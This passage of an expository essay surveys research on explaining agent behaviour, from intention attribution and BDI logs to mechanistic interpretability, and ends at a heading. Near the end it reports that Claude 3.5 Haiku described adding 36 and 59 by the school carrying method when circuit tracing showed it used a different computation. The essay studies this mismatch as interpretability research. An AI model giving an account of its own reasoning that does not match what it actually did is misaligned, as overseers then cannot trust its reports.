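The researcher then lists desires the agent might have. A desire consists of an action and the states in which that action would satisfy it, such as stopping when there is a stop sign ahead. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will go on to do so from its present state, summed over all the paths that lead to fulfilment.

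Suppose a nurse suspects that the delivery robot takes route B to use the charging point there. In 100 recorded trips, the robot took B 60 times and charged on 6 of those 60. Its intention to charge is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 at the junction and only 0.1 once it is on B, so charging is not a good explanation for taking B.

The desire to deliver the medicine does not explain why the robot prefers route B either, only why it is travelling to the ward. If the robot completes 95% of its deliveries on both routes, its intention to deliver is 0.95 whichever route it takes. The method can only rank the desires it is given, so someone would have to think of another, such as avoiding people, and add it to the list.

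Montese and colleagues have applied the method to recordings of real driving, describing behaviour in terms of desires such as letting a pedestrian cross. If a user asks why a car stopped when another vehicle suddenly merged into its path, the answer might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping achieved this. The method can also identify misconduct, such as ignoring a stop sign. Montese's short paper outlines a doctoral project and gives no figures for the accuracy of the explanations.

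A low intention is also ambiguous, as Montese points out, because it combines how much the agent pursues something with how achievable it is. The robot stopped to charge on 6 of its 60 trips down B. Its intention to charge is 0.06 whether the charging point was always free and the robot rarely tried to use it, or the robot tried on every trip but found the point occupied on 54 of them.

Montese's solution, still in development, compares this figure with the agent's "potential intention", the highest value it could reach if it always chose the best action for that desire. If the point is always free, the robot could reach 1 by always taking B and charging, so 0.06 is a sign of little interest. If the point is free only a tenth of the time, the maximum is 0.1, and 0.06 is a sign of considerable interest. Estimating these probabilities requires recordings of enough attempts, so an observer cannot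 tell from the recordings how often charging would succeed at a point the robot never visited.

The method also requires assumptions about how goals combine. According to Montese, existing methods treat an agent as pursuing one goal at a time, or whichever goals seem most probable. A car preparing to change lanes has at least two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and it may give up one for the other when a vehicle appears. Montese wants to infer these priorities from the agent's choices, so that an explanation could be "I prioritised safety over lane-changing; therefore, I stopped."

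The first person is misleading here because it sounds like a report of the car's deliberation, when the explainer would have inferred it from patterns in the car's behaviour. A car with a simple rule to brake for any close object would produce the same pattern without ranking any goals. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, warns that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous and that whoever does so must justify it. The attributed intention may predict the car's behaviour well, but the explainer has ascribed it to the car, like the belief ascribed to the robot that looked up its route in a table.

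### An agent that learns its own goals

An agent can also observe itself in the same way. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues describe a program they built, in which one component, the executor, acts and another, the observer, watches it. The executor follows its instructions and contains no description of its goals or abilities. The observer receives the same sensor data and sees each action the executor takes. From these, it learns what the actions do and what they seem to be for.

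The task was to stack three blocks, with A on B and B on C. The blocks start on any of four spaces on a table or on top of each other, which allows 120 starting arrangements. The executor solved all 120, and the observer then processed the recordings, mostly by comparing lists of facts:

- **Effects:** the facts that changed when the executor took an action. Moving a block puts it in a new place and leaves the old place clear.
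- **Preconditions:** the changeable facts that were true every time the executor took the action. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it and its destination is clear.
- **Goals:** the changeable facts that were true at the end of every run.

Some moves occurred too rarely for this comparison to work directly. If the executor had moved A from a particular space to B only twice, irrelevant facts could have been true both times and looked like preconditions. The observer therefore first pooled all moves into a general pattern, "move a block from one place to another".

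The learned goals were that A is on B, that B is on C and that the top of A is clear. The third may be only a side effect of the other two, because in this world the top of A is always clear when the three blocks are in the right order. Botelho and colleagues recognized this problem but did not solve it. An observer of the delivery robot would have the same difficulty. Every successful delivery ends with both the medicine and the robot on the ward, so the observer could not tell from these endings that the hospital cares only about the medicine. The observer would need to see a case where the medicine reaches the ward without the robot, such as when a nurse meets the robot halfway and carries the medicine in.

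The observer explains an action by the useful facts it produced. A fact is useful if it is one of the goals or if a later action depended on it. In one run, the executor moved A from B to an empty space on the table. The observer explains that this cleared B, which the executor moved next, and put A where the executor could pick it up later.

That run also shows that the method can explain a wasted move as if it had a purpose. The executor began by moving A from C onto B, then took it off again in the next step. It could have put A straight on the table and finished in three moves instead of four. But "A is on B" is one of the learned goals, so under the published rules the first move counts as achieving a goal, and a listener would be given that as the reason for it, even though the next move undid it.

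Botelho and colleagues say that it does not matter for their purposes whether goals really guide the executor. They want an agent that can see itself as having goals, so that events can matter to it, and they distinguish this from conscious feeling. But whether goals guide the executor matters a great deal when the aim is to explain its behaviour. The observer's account of what each action changed is well supported, but its account of why the executor acted is an interpretation, even though the same program produces both. The learned goals and action descriptions were still useful. When the researchers gave them to a planning algorithm, it solved the task more efficiently than the executor.

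The experiment's conditions were also unusually favourable to the observer. It had perfect information, knew when each run had ended, and saw only successful runs in which every action had the same effect each time. Nothing except the agent moved the blocks. In a hospital, a nurse might close a door just as the robot sets off, and an observer that only compared the facts before and after would list the closed door as an effect of driving.

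### What self-explanation requires

Rörbeck's thesis proposes four requirements for an agent to explain itself without a person interpreting its records. The agent must be able to acquire and use knowledge of causes, inspect and revise its own knowledge, estimate how confident it should be in each piece of that knowledge, and draw new conclusions from what it knows.

These requirements rule out some well-known designs. SOAR, for instance, could easily link an action to the rule that proposed it. But SOAR agents use reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken their preferences between actions according to past rewards. This leaves little record of why an agent came to prefer one action over another, so it can explain little beyond which rule proposed the action.

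Rörbeck considers a system called AERA the most promising. AERA learns many small causal models, each of which links a situation or command to a result. It can use a model forwards to predict what will happen, or backwards to find possible ways to bring something about. In the thesis's example, AERA controls a simulated robot arm that has to move a sphere to position 15. It works backwards from this goal to the subgoal of having the hand at position 0, and from there to the command "move the hand by −25". It can then explain the command simply by retracing these steps.

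This explanation differs from those of Botelho's observer because AERA used the goal and the causal models to choose the command. It is a mechanistic explanation, and it is faithful if the record is accurate. AERA also simulates several courses of action before choosing one, so it can compare what it did with the alternatives it considered. These comparisons are only as good as its learned models. If AERA has learned a false model of what the hand does, it can choose a command that is bound to fail and still explain that choice faithfully.

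NARS, the other system Rörbeck examines closely, is better at expressing uncertainty. It attaches two numbers to every statement. Frequency reflects how often the statement has turned out true, and confidence reflects how much evidence there is. Suppose a delivery robot using NARS has been late on 8 of the 10 occasions when the corridor was crowded. If it had been late on 80 out of 100, the frequency for "a crowd leads to a late delivery" would be the same, but the confidence would be higher. An explainer could pass both numbers on to the nurse.

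NARS has more trouble explaining causes. It can represent that one event regularly follows another, but the first may not cause the second. If visitors always arrive shortly after the lunch trolley, NARS might infer that the trolley leads to visitors, when both follow the hospital's timetable. Rörbeck accepts that NARS can give a causal explanation only when the earlier event is the cause, and the order of events alone cannot establish that.

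Neither system has yet explained itself in the full sense. In the AERA example, a person traces the decisions using a separate display program, and Rörbeck says only that AERA could conceivably learn to explain itself if it had that goal. The thesis examines what the two designs make possible and does not measure how good their explanations are.

Rörbeck also holds that a good explanation must be testable by experiment. If someone says that a door failed to open because it was locked, one can test this by unlocking it and trying again. Sending the delivery robot out again with fewer people on A tests its explanation in the same way.

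## Giving both kinds of explanation from one record

Noble and the philosopher Manuel de Pinedo argued in 2004 that a mechanistic explanation needs an "ecological" one beside it, which describes the agent as a whole in its environment. On their view, an engineer with a complete trace of the delivery robot, and the results of every experiment she could run on it, would still have something left to explain. *Beyond persons* (de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, 2007) sets out the argument in full.

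### The agent that catches circles

Their main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer evolved to study very simple forms of cognition. The agent moves left and right along a track while circles and diamonds fall towards it. Seven range sensors feed five artificial neurons, which control two motors. Agents that were better at catching circles and avoiding diamonds were more likely to pass on their design, and the best one succeeded more than 97% of the time.

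Beer then worked out mathematically how the agent's network interacts with the falling shapes. His analysis did not need any part of the network to be a circle detector, and he took this as a reason to doubt that theories of cognition need internal representations. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble agree with him about representations, but they object that he also wants to give up descriptions of what the whole agent does, as if an agent could not distinguish circles from diamonds without an internal representation of a circle.

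Their argument starts from the fact that a mechanistic explanation has to explain something. Beer set out to explain how the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, a description that covers the agent and its surroundings together. This description does not appear in his equations, and a reader with only the equations would find it very hard to work out that the activity served to catch circles. The equations also cannot replace the description. Beer had to rely on it to decide which features of the surroundings to include in them, so deriving it from them would be circular.

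They make a similar point about a frog. A diagram of its nerves can show how an image on its eye made its tongue move. But the frog stuck out its tongue to catch what it saw as a fly, and this explanation is about the frog rather than its nerves.

If the labels are removed from the delivery robot's trace, for example, the comparison of the two routes becomes 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7; 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6; 6 < 7; output 2. This describes the calculation completely, but nobody could tell from it that the 0.5 multiplies the number of people in a corridor rather than the number of doors or flights of stairs. The nurse asked about corridors and people, so the unlabeled trace would not answer her question.

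This supports a weaker conclusion than the one de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble draw. The nurse needs the labels to understand the mechanism, but the mechanism could still be a complete account of what happened. An opponent could also describe Beer's experiment in purely physical terms. Each falling object has one of two outlines, and the simulation favoured agents that ended up close to objects with the first and far from objects with the second. "Catching circles" would then be only a convenient abbreviation for this description.

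Their argument also does not clearly cover designed machines. They hold that anything produced by adaptive evolution counts as an agent but leave open whether anything else does, so a thermostat or a programmed robot may not qualify. The weaker conclusion does not depend on evolution, and it is the one that matters for building an explainer. Most people can use a record of a robot's steps only if something connects those steps to the robot's surroundings.

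An ecological explanation can make this connection, but it is not the same as an ontological one. "Route A is a busy route" is ontological, and would be true even if the hospital had no robots. "The robot keeps to corridors with few people in them" is ecological, because it describes how a robot deals with its surroundings, and it does not imply what kinds of corridor there are. The two overlap when an ontology classifies things by their role for the agent. If circles are food for Beer's agent, then "that is food" is both ontological and ecological, as is "a busy route is a less suitable kind of route for a delivery robot".

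### One log, three levels

In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) propose making the connection in stages. Their framework turns the log of one run into three accounts for different readers. The implementation level is for developers and uses the terms of the programming language. The design level is for software designers and uses general BDI terms such as belief, goal and intention. The domain level is for end users and uses the terms of their own work or household.

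An extended version of the Jason interpreter produces the log, so programmers do not have to write logging instructions. It records 26 types of event, including new perceptions, messages, changes of belief, the plans available for a goal, and completed actions. A template turns each event into a sentence. Yan and colleagues call the sequence of sentences a narrative, and define an explanation of an event as the part of the narrative that is causally linked to it.

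Each level has three components: a set of event types *E*, a mapping function *b* and an explanation function *ρ*. The mapping function states which lower-level events make up a higher-level one. For example,

*b*(new intention) = {plan selected, intention created},

so whenever the log contains those two entries for the same goal, the design narrative gets one sentence about a new intention. Similarly, the removal of one belief and the addition of another become a single updated belief. The design level has only 12 types of event.

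The explanation function links events at the same level. At the design level, it explains an action by the intention behind it, and an intention by its goal. It traces a failed goal to a failed intention, and that intention to a failed action. At the implementation level, it returns only the most recent goal created under the same intention.

Yan and colleagues require the levels to agree. If one design event explains another, the log entries behind the first must explain those behind the second. Their own explanation functions do not meet this requirement. At the design level, an intention explains an action. The log entries behind that intention are "plan selected" and "intention created", but at the implementation level only the creation of a goal can explain anything. A developer who asks why the agent acted therefore learns its goal, while a designer also learns which plan it used. Yan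 and colleagues present the implementation-level function as a simple example that could be improved. An obvious improvement would be to add the selected plan to its answers.

### The robot that refuses a beer

Their running example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, subject to a daily limit. When the owner asks for too many, the robot sends an apology instead. The implementation narrative of this refusal has 12 entries, some of which only a Jason programmer would want, such as the reasoning cycle number. In the much shorter design narrative, the robot adopts the goal that its owner has a beer, has no applicable plan, forms an intention to handle the failure, and sends the apology.

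The researchers' prototype produces these two levels. A user uploads the logs after a run, reads the narrative on a web page and selects an event to see its explanation. The explanation for why the robot sent the apology is that it had an intention to manage the failure of the goal "has(owner, beer)", using plan "p__3". This is correct, but it leaves out the daily limit, which the owner would call the reason.

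The domain level is meant to supply that reason, but the prototype does not include this level. Yan and colleagues sketch how it could work, using a rule that labels a dropped goal followed by the plan for too much beer as the event "beer request refused due to daily limits". A person has to write this rule, because the log does not show whether a plan enforces a health regulation or handles a broken fridge. Yan and colleagues suggest taking such knowledge from the documents in which designers and users agree on what a system should do, such as descriptions of typical uses.

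The beer robot also shows why the lower levels remain useful once a domain level exists. When it refuses a beer, it apologises and says it may not give its owner more than 10 a day. But the printed code makes it refuse only when the owner has already had more than 10 that day, so the owner can have an eleventh. A domain-level explanation would just cite the limit of 10. A developer could find the mistake in the log, which would contain 11 entries recording a beer consumed.

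Yan and colleagues planted two bugs to try out the prototype. First they removed the instruction to open the fridge. The narrative showed that the robot had given up its goal because the action "get beer" had failed, but not that the fridge was closed, since the log covers only the agent. Then they removed the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery, and the robot ordered more beer as soon as some arrived. This narrative was more helpful because it showed the robot choosing a plan whose condition was that no beer was available, so a developer could work out that the belief was out of date.

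The prototype cannot answer "why not?" questions. In the printed narrative of the second bug, the list of options contains only the plan the robot could use, not the one it rejected or the condition that ruled it out. The researchers also have not tested the prototype with users, so it is unknown whether people would choose the level that suits them or benefit from having three levels.

### The delivery robot at three levels

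The delivery robot's drive down route B would look like this:

| Level | Event | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | External action drive(b) triggered; external action drive(b) executed | Goal reach(ward) created |
| Design | Action drive(b) executed following intention 1 | New intention 1 created for goal reach(ward) using plan take_b |
| Domain | The robot took the clear route to the ward | The other route was busy |

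A program could generate the first two rows from the log. For the third row, it would also need the information that B is a route and a definition of what makes a route busy or clear, both of which an ontology can supply. It would also need a mapping rule for when it is right to cite a route being busy or clear as the reason for the robot's choice, and this rule is easy to get wrong.

The simplest rule would report, whenever the robot drove down B, that it was avoiding a busy route. This would be false on mornings when the battery was low and the robot went that way to charge. A better rule would apply only when the robot had selected the plan "take_b", but it could still give a false explanation. If route A took 7 minutes and had nobody on it, its total would still be 7 and the robot would still select "take_b", although there was no crowd to avoid.

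A reliable rule has to use the robot's own cost figures. Route B's cost was 6, and route A's was 7 with six people on it but would have been 4 with nobody on it. The robot would therefore have taken A if it had been empty, so the explainer can fairly say that the robot took B because A was busy. A mechanistic record can thus show that an ontological explanation is faithful. However, the log must contain the costs, and none of the 26 event types covers them, so the engineer would have to add one.

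The levels do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of explanation. The implementation and design levels are both mechanistic, at different degrees of detail. A domain narrative can also be mechanistic. "The robot received a request, found that the owner was over the limit, and refused" describes a sequence of steps, although it uses only household terms. The ontological explanation would be that this was a request for a beer over the limit, and that the robot has to refuse such requests.

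### When no single agent has the explanation

Suppose the hospital has five delivery robots that must all reach the same ward at ten o'clock. They receive the same forecast, calculate the same costs and take route B, where they block the service corridor. Each robot's trace correctly explains why that robot was there, but no trace contains a decision to block the corridor. An explanation of the blockage has to include the shared forecast and the lack of a rule limiting how many robots can use the corridor at once.

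In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues write that examining agents one at a time does not always reveal how they will behave together. In *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose productivity falls. Operators postpone a task and a manager follows a new procedure, but none of them intends to lower productivity.

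Woodgate and colleagues warn that giving agents more information can let each one pursue its own aims more efficiently while making the overall result worse. If all five robots learned at the same moment that the service corridor was blocked, they might all turn round and block the main one.

In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues extend the three-level framework to systems of this kind. In multi-agent oriented programming (MAOP), engineers program an environment and an organisation as well as the agents. The environment contains shared objects that agents can use, such as an electronic auction. The organisation consists of groups, roles, goals and norms. Interaction, which includes messages between agents, connects these three dimensions. They plan to log events in all four.

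In the paper's example, a man called Giacomo wants to build a house. He holds an auction for each task, such as laying the floors, and hires the winning companies. A virtual organisation then coordinates the work. These are some of the questions and answers that Yan and colleagues would like the system to handle, slightly reworded:

| Dimension | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Why did company E lay the floors? | It had acquired the goal of laying them |
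| Environment | Why did the current bid in the floor auction change? | An agent had used the auction's "bid" operation |
| Organisation | Why did the norm for laying the floors not apply to the bricklayer yet? | The site was not ready |
| Interaction | Why did the organisation send company E an obligation to lay the floors? | Company E had bid in the floor auction |

The last answer is weak, because any company that lost the auction had bid too. They give a better example, in which company E took on the role of bricklayer because winning the floor auction "counts as" playing that role. A count-as rule gives an event in the world a status within the organisation. The explanation is ontological, since it depends on what winning an auction counts as in this organisation, but a program can confirm from the log that company E won.

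The paper's first explanation function links each event to the beginning of whatever it belongs to, so it would explain company E's obligation to lay the floors by saying that someone had created the plan for building the house. This explanation is true, but it would apply equally to every other obligation in the project. A more informative function follows the causes from one component to another, for example from a recorded bid back to the company's action and then to the goal behind it. This requires the program to match log entries that may come from different machines and put them in the right order.

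The domain level is unfinished here too, and the researchers are still building the system, so these questions and answers illustrate what it should do once built.

If the organisation itself needs explaining, someone has to be in a position to explain it. Yan and colleagues distinguish four cases in their paper on organisations:

- In an ant colony, the organisation emerges from what the ants do, and only an outside observer can describe it.
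- Agents that notice some patterns of cooperation around them can describe those patterns, but their accounts may contradict each other.
- If an engineer has built the organisation's rules into the agents' code, the agents follow the rules but cannot reason about them.
- If the agents have access to a written specification of the organisation, they can reason about it, and so could cite it in an explanation.

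The five delivery robots are in much the same position as the ants. They could not explain the blockage even if each had a perfect trace.

Yan and colleagues also separate an organisation's requirements, its specification and its current state. This helps to find out what went wrong in the service corridor. Nobody may have asked for a limit on the number of robots, the designer may have left out a limit that the hospital asked for, or the robots may have broken a limit that the designer included. The corridor looks the same in all three cases, but a different person has to fix the problem in each.

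### Agents that reason in ontological terms

The multi-level framework starts with a log in a programmer's terms and adds the users' terms later. Nirenburg and colleagues instead start with language-endowed intelligent agents (LEIAs), which already reason in ontological terms. Their LEIAs are a drone and a ground vehicle that search for a man's lost keys.

Each robot has two layers. The upper layer interprets what the robot hears and sees, reasons about it and makes decisions, mostly using hand-built knowledge. The lower layer uses machine learning and other data-driven tools to recognise objects and control movement. While the robots work, "under-the-hood panels" on the screen show what the upper layer is doing.

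Danny, who owns the keys, types his request from somewhere else. Both robots translate it into a structure of ontological concepts, which one panel displays. The concepts are unambiguous, unlike the English words, which may have several meanings. A second panel shows the agenda of the ground vehicle, which leads the team. A third shows its "thoughts", English sentences that the system produces for human readers.

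Once Danny has described the keys and said where he last saw them, the ground vehicle proposes searching the apartment, and the drone agrees. The drone has done much of the same reasoning independently, because each robot has its own upper layer. The robots search zone by zone and tell each other the result after each zone. Another panel shows what a robot is looking at, again in ontological terms, such as a particular spot on a striped carpet.

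When the ground vehicle finds the keys, it stops and reports to the drone and then to Danny. It words the two reports differently. The robots use compass directions, so "north of the couch" suits the drone, but most people would prefer "behind the couch".

The panels provide material for both kinds of explanation. The interpretation of Danny's message shows what kind of request it was and what kind of object he had lost. The agenda and the thoughts show the steps that followed. Because they all use the same ontological language, the steps can be connected to the things they concern without writing mapping rules afterwards. But someone has to build the ontology beforehand, and the robots cannot record a distinction that it lacks.

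The upper layer represents which zones exist and orders the search. The panels leave out the lower layer, which controls how the robots move within a zone. Nirenburg and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that nobody gains anything from asking a robot how it reaches for something or stays upright.

That is reasonable as long as everything works. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, observe that people usually explain success by reasons and failure by mechanisms. If John drives to the supermarket, we can explain the trip by saying that he wanted milk and thought he could get it there. If he has a stroke and crashes on the way, the explanation has to mention his brain. If the ground vehicle had searched the right zone and missed the keys, the panels might show only that it searched there and found nothing. Danny would want to know whether it had failed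 to look behind the couch or had looked and not recognised the keys, and the lower layer would hold the answer.

The paper demonstrates one search in a simulated apartment and does not include a user study. Nirenburg and colleagues propose the panels as an alternative to benchmarks for evaluating systems. The panels let an expert check whether a robot reached the right result for a sensible reason, which the expert could not tell from a benchmark score. But one successful run does not show how often the reasoning goes wrong, or whether someone like Danny could follow it. The researchers note that adding content to an explanation does not necessarily make it better.

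They also claim, much more broadly, that systems based on machine learning cannot explain themselves and that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". Their strongest argument is that rationales constructed after the fact may not be the real reasons for the output. This is a good reason to distrust those rationales, but it does not show that faithful explanations are impossible.

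Nirenburg and colleagues' evidence from medicine is weaker. By June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 343 medical devices that used AI or machine learning, most of them for radiology, yet the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that they had not replaced a single radiologist. Doctors may well be reluctant to rely on devices that cannot explain their results. But a device can be widely used without replacing anyone, and the researchers themselves recommend using unexplainable systems as assistants to experts.

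The claim also conflates whether a system can explain itself with whether people can explain it. A neural network may be unable to reliably explain its own workings, but researchers can still change parts of it and observe what happens to the output, as the engineer did with the delivery robot's surroundings. It does seem true, though, that a trained network, unlike a LEIA, does not come with a record in terms that people already understand.

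## Explaining agents built on neural networks and language models

Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's cost formula with a neural network. The network receives the minutes and the number of people for each route, and outputs "A" or "B". Its weights determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it. A training program adjusted these weights until the network made the same choices as the old planner in thousands of recorded deliveries, so no engineer wrote the network's rule. An execution trace could record the activity of every unit when the robot chose route B, but no unit is labeled "cost" or "people". An engineer who wants a mechanistic explanation therefore first has to find out what the parts are.

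### Finding the parts and testing them

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a neural network as biologists study an organism. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition) and assign each task to a part of the network (localisation). They can then build a new system from the proposed parts and check whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). In practice, they go back and forth between these activities.

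The engineer might first suppose that the network works out a penalty for the people on each route, adds the minutes and compares the totals. She looks for units whose activity rises with the number of people on route A, and finds a group of 12. This is only a correlation, so she intervenes by running the network with six people on A but giving the 12 units the activity they had in an earlier run with two. If these units carry the number of people to the rest of the network, the robot should now choose A, as it does when two people are really there. If it still chooses B, the 12 units may track the number of people without affecting the choice, or other units may carry the number as well.

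Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the general form of this test. A simple causal model, such as "penalty plus minutes gives cost", is an abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a group of units and changing that group has the same effect as changing the variable. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and the engineer should also try swaps with other numbers of people and with the units she thinks represent the minutes.

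Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues generated the image that most strongly activated each unit in the first five layers, labelled the units, and grouped them into families. They also traced the connections backwards from the units that responded to curves. They found that units for simple striped patterns fed into units for short lines, which fed into units for longer lines and rough curves, which fed into the curve detectors.

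The team also tested the units on artificial curves to check whether they detected curves in general or only particular curved objects. The colour and filling of the shapes made no difference. Finally, one team member set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design, and this network responded to the test images very much as the original did. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

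A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so single units are often not the useful parts for an explanation. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic dealt with this in a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of 512 units as combinations of more than 4,000 "features". Individual features responded to, for example, Hebrew text, legal language or DNA sequences. A human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the units. Activating a feature also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which suggests that the features help produce that behaviour and are not just convenient labels.

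### Single answers or the whole system

Most explainable AI methods require much less work than this. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a system's behaviour around a single case and reports which inputs mattered most. For the delivery robot, it might report that the six people on route A mattered most. A counterfactual method might report that the robot would have taken A with three people on it. Researchers usually match a method to each question and audience, an approach Kästner and Crook call "divide and conquer".

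They accept that these methods work well for many questions. But they object that a collection of such answers doesn't show how the system works as a whole, so nobody can use it to predict behaviour in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. A method that highlights influential parts of an image would highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

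The same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans luggage for weapons, and testing cannot rule it out because nobody can try every possible image. Kästner and Crook also point out that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations.

The CLIP example shows that knowing a system's parts can explain a puzzling failure. It is weaker evidence that researchers can understand whole systems, since they only had to find one kind of unit. The curve study is similarly limited, since it explained how one family of detectors works in the early layers of InceptionV1. Rabiza notes that InceptionV1 has 22 layers and 5 to 6 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is much larger, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

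Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to examine parameters one by one, because they look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. Many of the curve detectors, for example, have the same design, rotated to different angles. They answer the objection that biologists still do not understand the brain by arguing that the makers of a network know every weight and can carry out any experiment on it with complete precision. They also hope that findings about one model will transfer to others, so that research can keep up with new releases. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report mixed results from attempts to find the same representations and algorithms in different models.

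Rabiza supports the same research strategy but expects less from it. In a large network, the behaviour of each component may depend so heavily on the others that researchers cannot separate them cleanly. He suggests that researchers may at best be able to explain small, local mechanisms, as neuroscientists do. Even a successful explanation may be no use to someone without technical training. The nurse would learn little from hearing about 12 units, and the engineer would have to translate what the units do into "the number of people on the route".

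Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. Some philosophers require a mechanism to have physical parts, whereas a network is a mathematical object that a computer simulates by multiplying tables of numbers. He answers that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which describes what each component does and deliberately leaves out the hardware. A sketch is usually enough to explain a decision. The robot's network, for example, would choose B on any chip that performed the calculations correctly, so an explanation of the choice can omit the chip. But if the chip were so slow that the robot reached the junction before the network had an answer, the explanation would have to mention the chip.

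### Choosing between rival explanations

Two groups of researchers analysed the same model performing the same mathematical task and produced mechanisms that each seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that the field needs agreed reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They take a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically.

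Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the observations it was designed to explain, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later observations. The rule "take B if there are 4 or more people on A" is accurate because it accounts for all ten of the engineer's original simulator runs, but it is not very fruitful because it fails when B takes 8 minutes.

An explanation should also be hard to vary, so that nobody can rescue it from awkward evidence by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score this as

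hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score. Suppose an explanation of the robot's network takes 20 bits to write down and gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten choices. With logarithms to base 2, its score is 10 × log(0.9) − 20, or about −21.5. Adding "except on Tuesdays" might make it fit all ten choices perfectly, but if the exception takes another 8 bits, the score falls to 0 − 28 = −28. The exception removes an error worth 1.5 bits at a cost of 8.

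Co-explanation measures whether an explanation connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. For two observations, it is

log(P(both) / (P(one) × P(the other))).

Suppose the robot chooses B and slows down at a corner, and a proposed explanation gives each event a probability of 0.5. If the explanation attributes both events to a single group of units that detects crowds, so that the events always occur together, the probability of both is 0.5 and the score is log(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. If it treats the events as independent, the probability of both is 0.25 and the score is 0.

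By these measures, current methods have different weaknesses. Grouping a network's inputs into clusters can help predict its behaviour, but it does not identify any causal steps. Sparse autoencoders partly do so, although researchers can often add features without a clear reason, and some features have little effect on what the network does. Circuit studies do identify causes, but researchers tend to explain one circuit at a time, without general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain or how they fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare some of this work to cataloguing beetle species without learning how they evolved.

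The method they rate most highly, called compact proofs, uses an explanation of a network to prove a guarantee about its behavior. The engineer might want to prove that the robot's network picks the better route in at least 95% of possible cases. She could run the network on every case without understanding how it works, but this takes far too long for a large network. If she knows how the network combines minutes and people, she can cover many cases in one step. A better explanation gives a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

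The formulas make comparisons more disciplined, but using them still requires judgement. An explanation in English doesn't come with probabilities, and its length in bits depends on what the reader already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has not settled on a measure of simplicity. Training is also not guaranteed to produce a simple mechanism, so the simpler of two explanations may be the false one.

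### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models can write explanations of their own behaviour, so researchers can compare what a model writes with what its parts did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used circuit tracing, which follows how one feature influences another between the question and the answer.

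To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum. The other determined from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The model then combined the results. For example, if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. A user who checked this explanation would find no mistake, because the method is correct, but the model had used a different one. The explanation probably differed from the computation because the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, by getting answers right during training.

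An intervention could distinguish the two methods. Suppose a researcher replaced the activity for the last digits 6 and 9 with the activity for 1 and 2, whose sum is 3, and left the rest of the model alone. If the model carried digits, there would be nothing to carry, so the tens would add up to 8 and the answer would be 83. If it estimated the size separately, the estimate would still be between 88 and 97, so the answer would be 93.

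Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock.

A simplified helix with one turn for every ten numbers shows how this could work. The number 36 is at 216 degrees, six tenths of the way round, and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. Height on the helix indicates how large the number is, so height and angle together identify 95.

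This account may be compatible with the one that describes two parallel paths. The height plays a similar role to the estimate of size, and the angle plays a similar role to the last digit. But the researchers studied different models, so the resemblance does not show that they found the same mechanism.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. The module also uses circular representations, and one of Goodfire's examples is finding the month six months after August. If the same module handles months and ordinary sums, a single mechanism explains both, which counts in the explanation's favor by the standard of co-explanation.

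### Does written reasoning report the causes?

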